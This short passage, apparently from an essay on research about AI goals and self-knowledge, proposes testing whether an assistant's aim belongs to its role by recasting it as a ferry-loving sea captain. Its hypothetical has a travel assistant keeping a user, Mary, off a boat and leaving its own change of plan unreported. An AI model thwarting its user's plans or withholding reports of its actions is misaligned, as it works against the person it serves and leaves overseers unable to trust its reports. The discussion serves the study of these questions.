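Engineers could test whether an aim belongs only to the character by changing the character. For example, they could instruct the assistant to play a sea captain who loves ferries. If it still keeps Mary off the boat, its aim doesn't depend on the role. If it books her a cabin, the aim belonged only to the helpful assistant character.

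To reflect on its own reasons, the assistant would also have to correctly identify itself. Ward distinguishes knowing facts about a kind of system from knowing that one is such a system. A model may know that travel assistants should report every change of plan but not report its own because it hasn't grasped that the rule applies to it. Ward knows of no evaluation of whether models can reflect on their goals and change them as a result. Such a test would have to specify what should change. If a new goal lasted only for one conversation, the next assistant to open Mary's file, running on the same weights, would start with the old goal.
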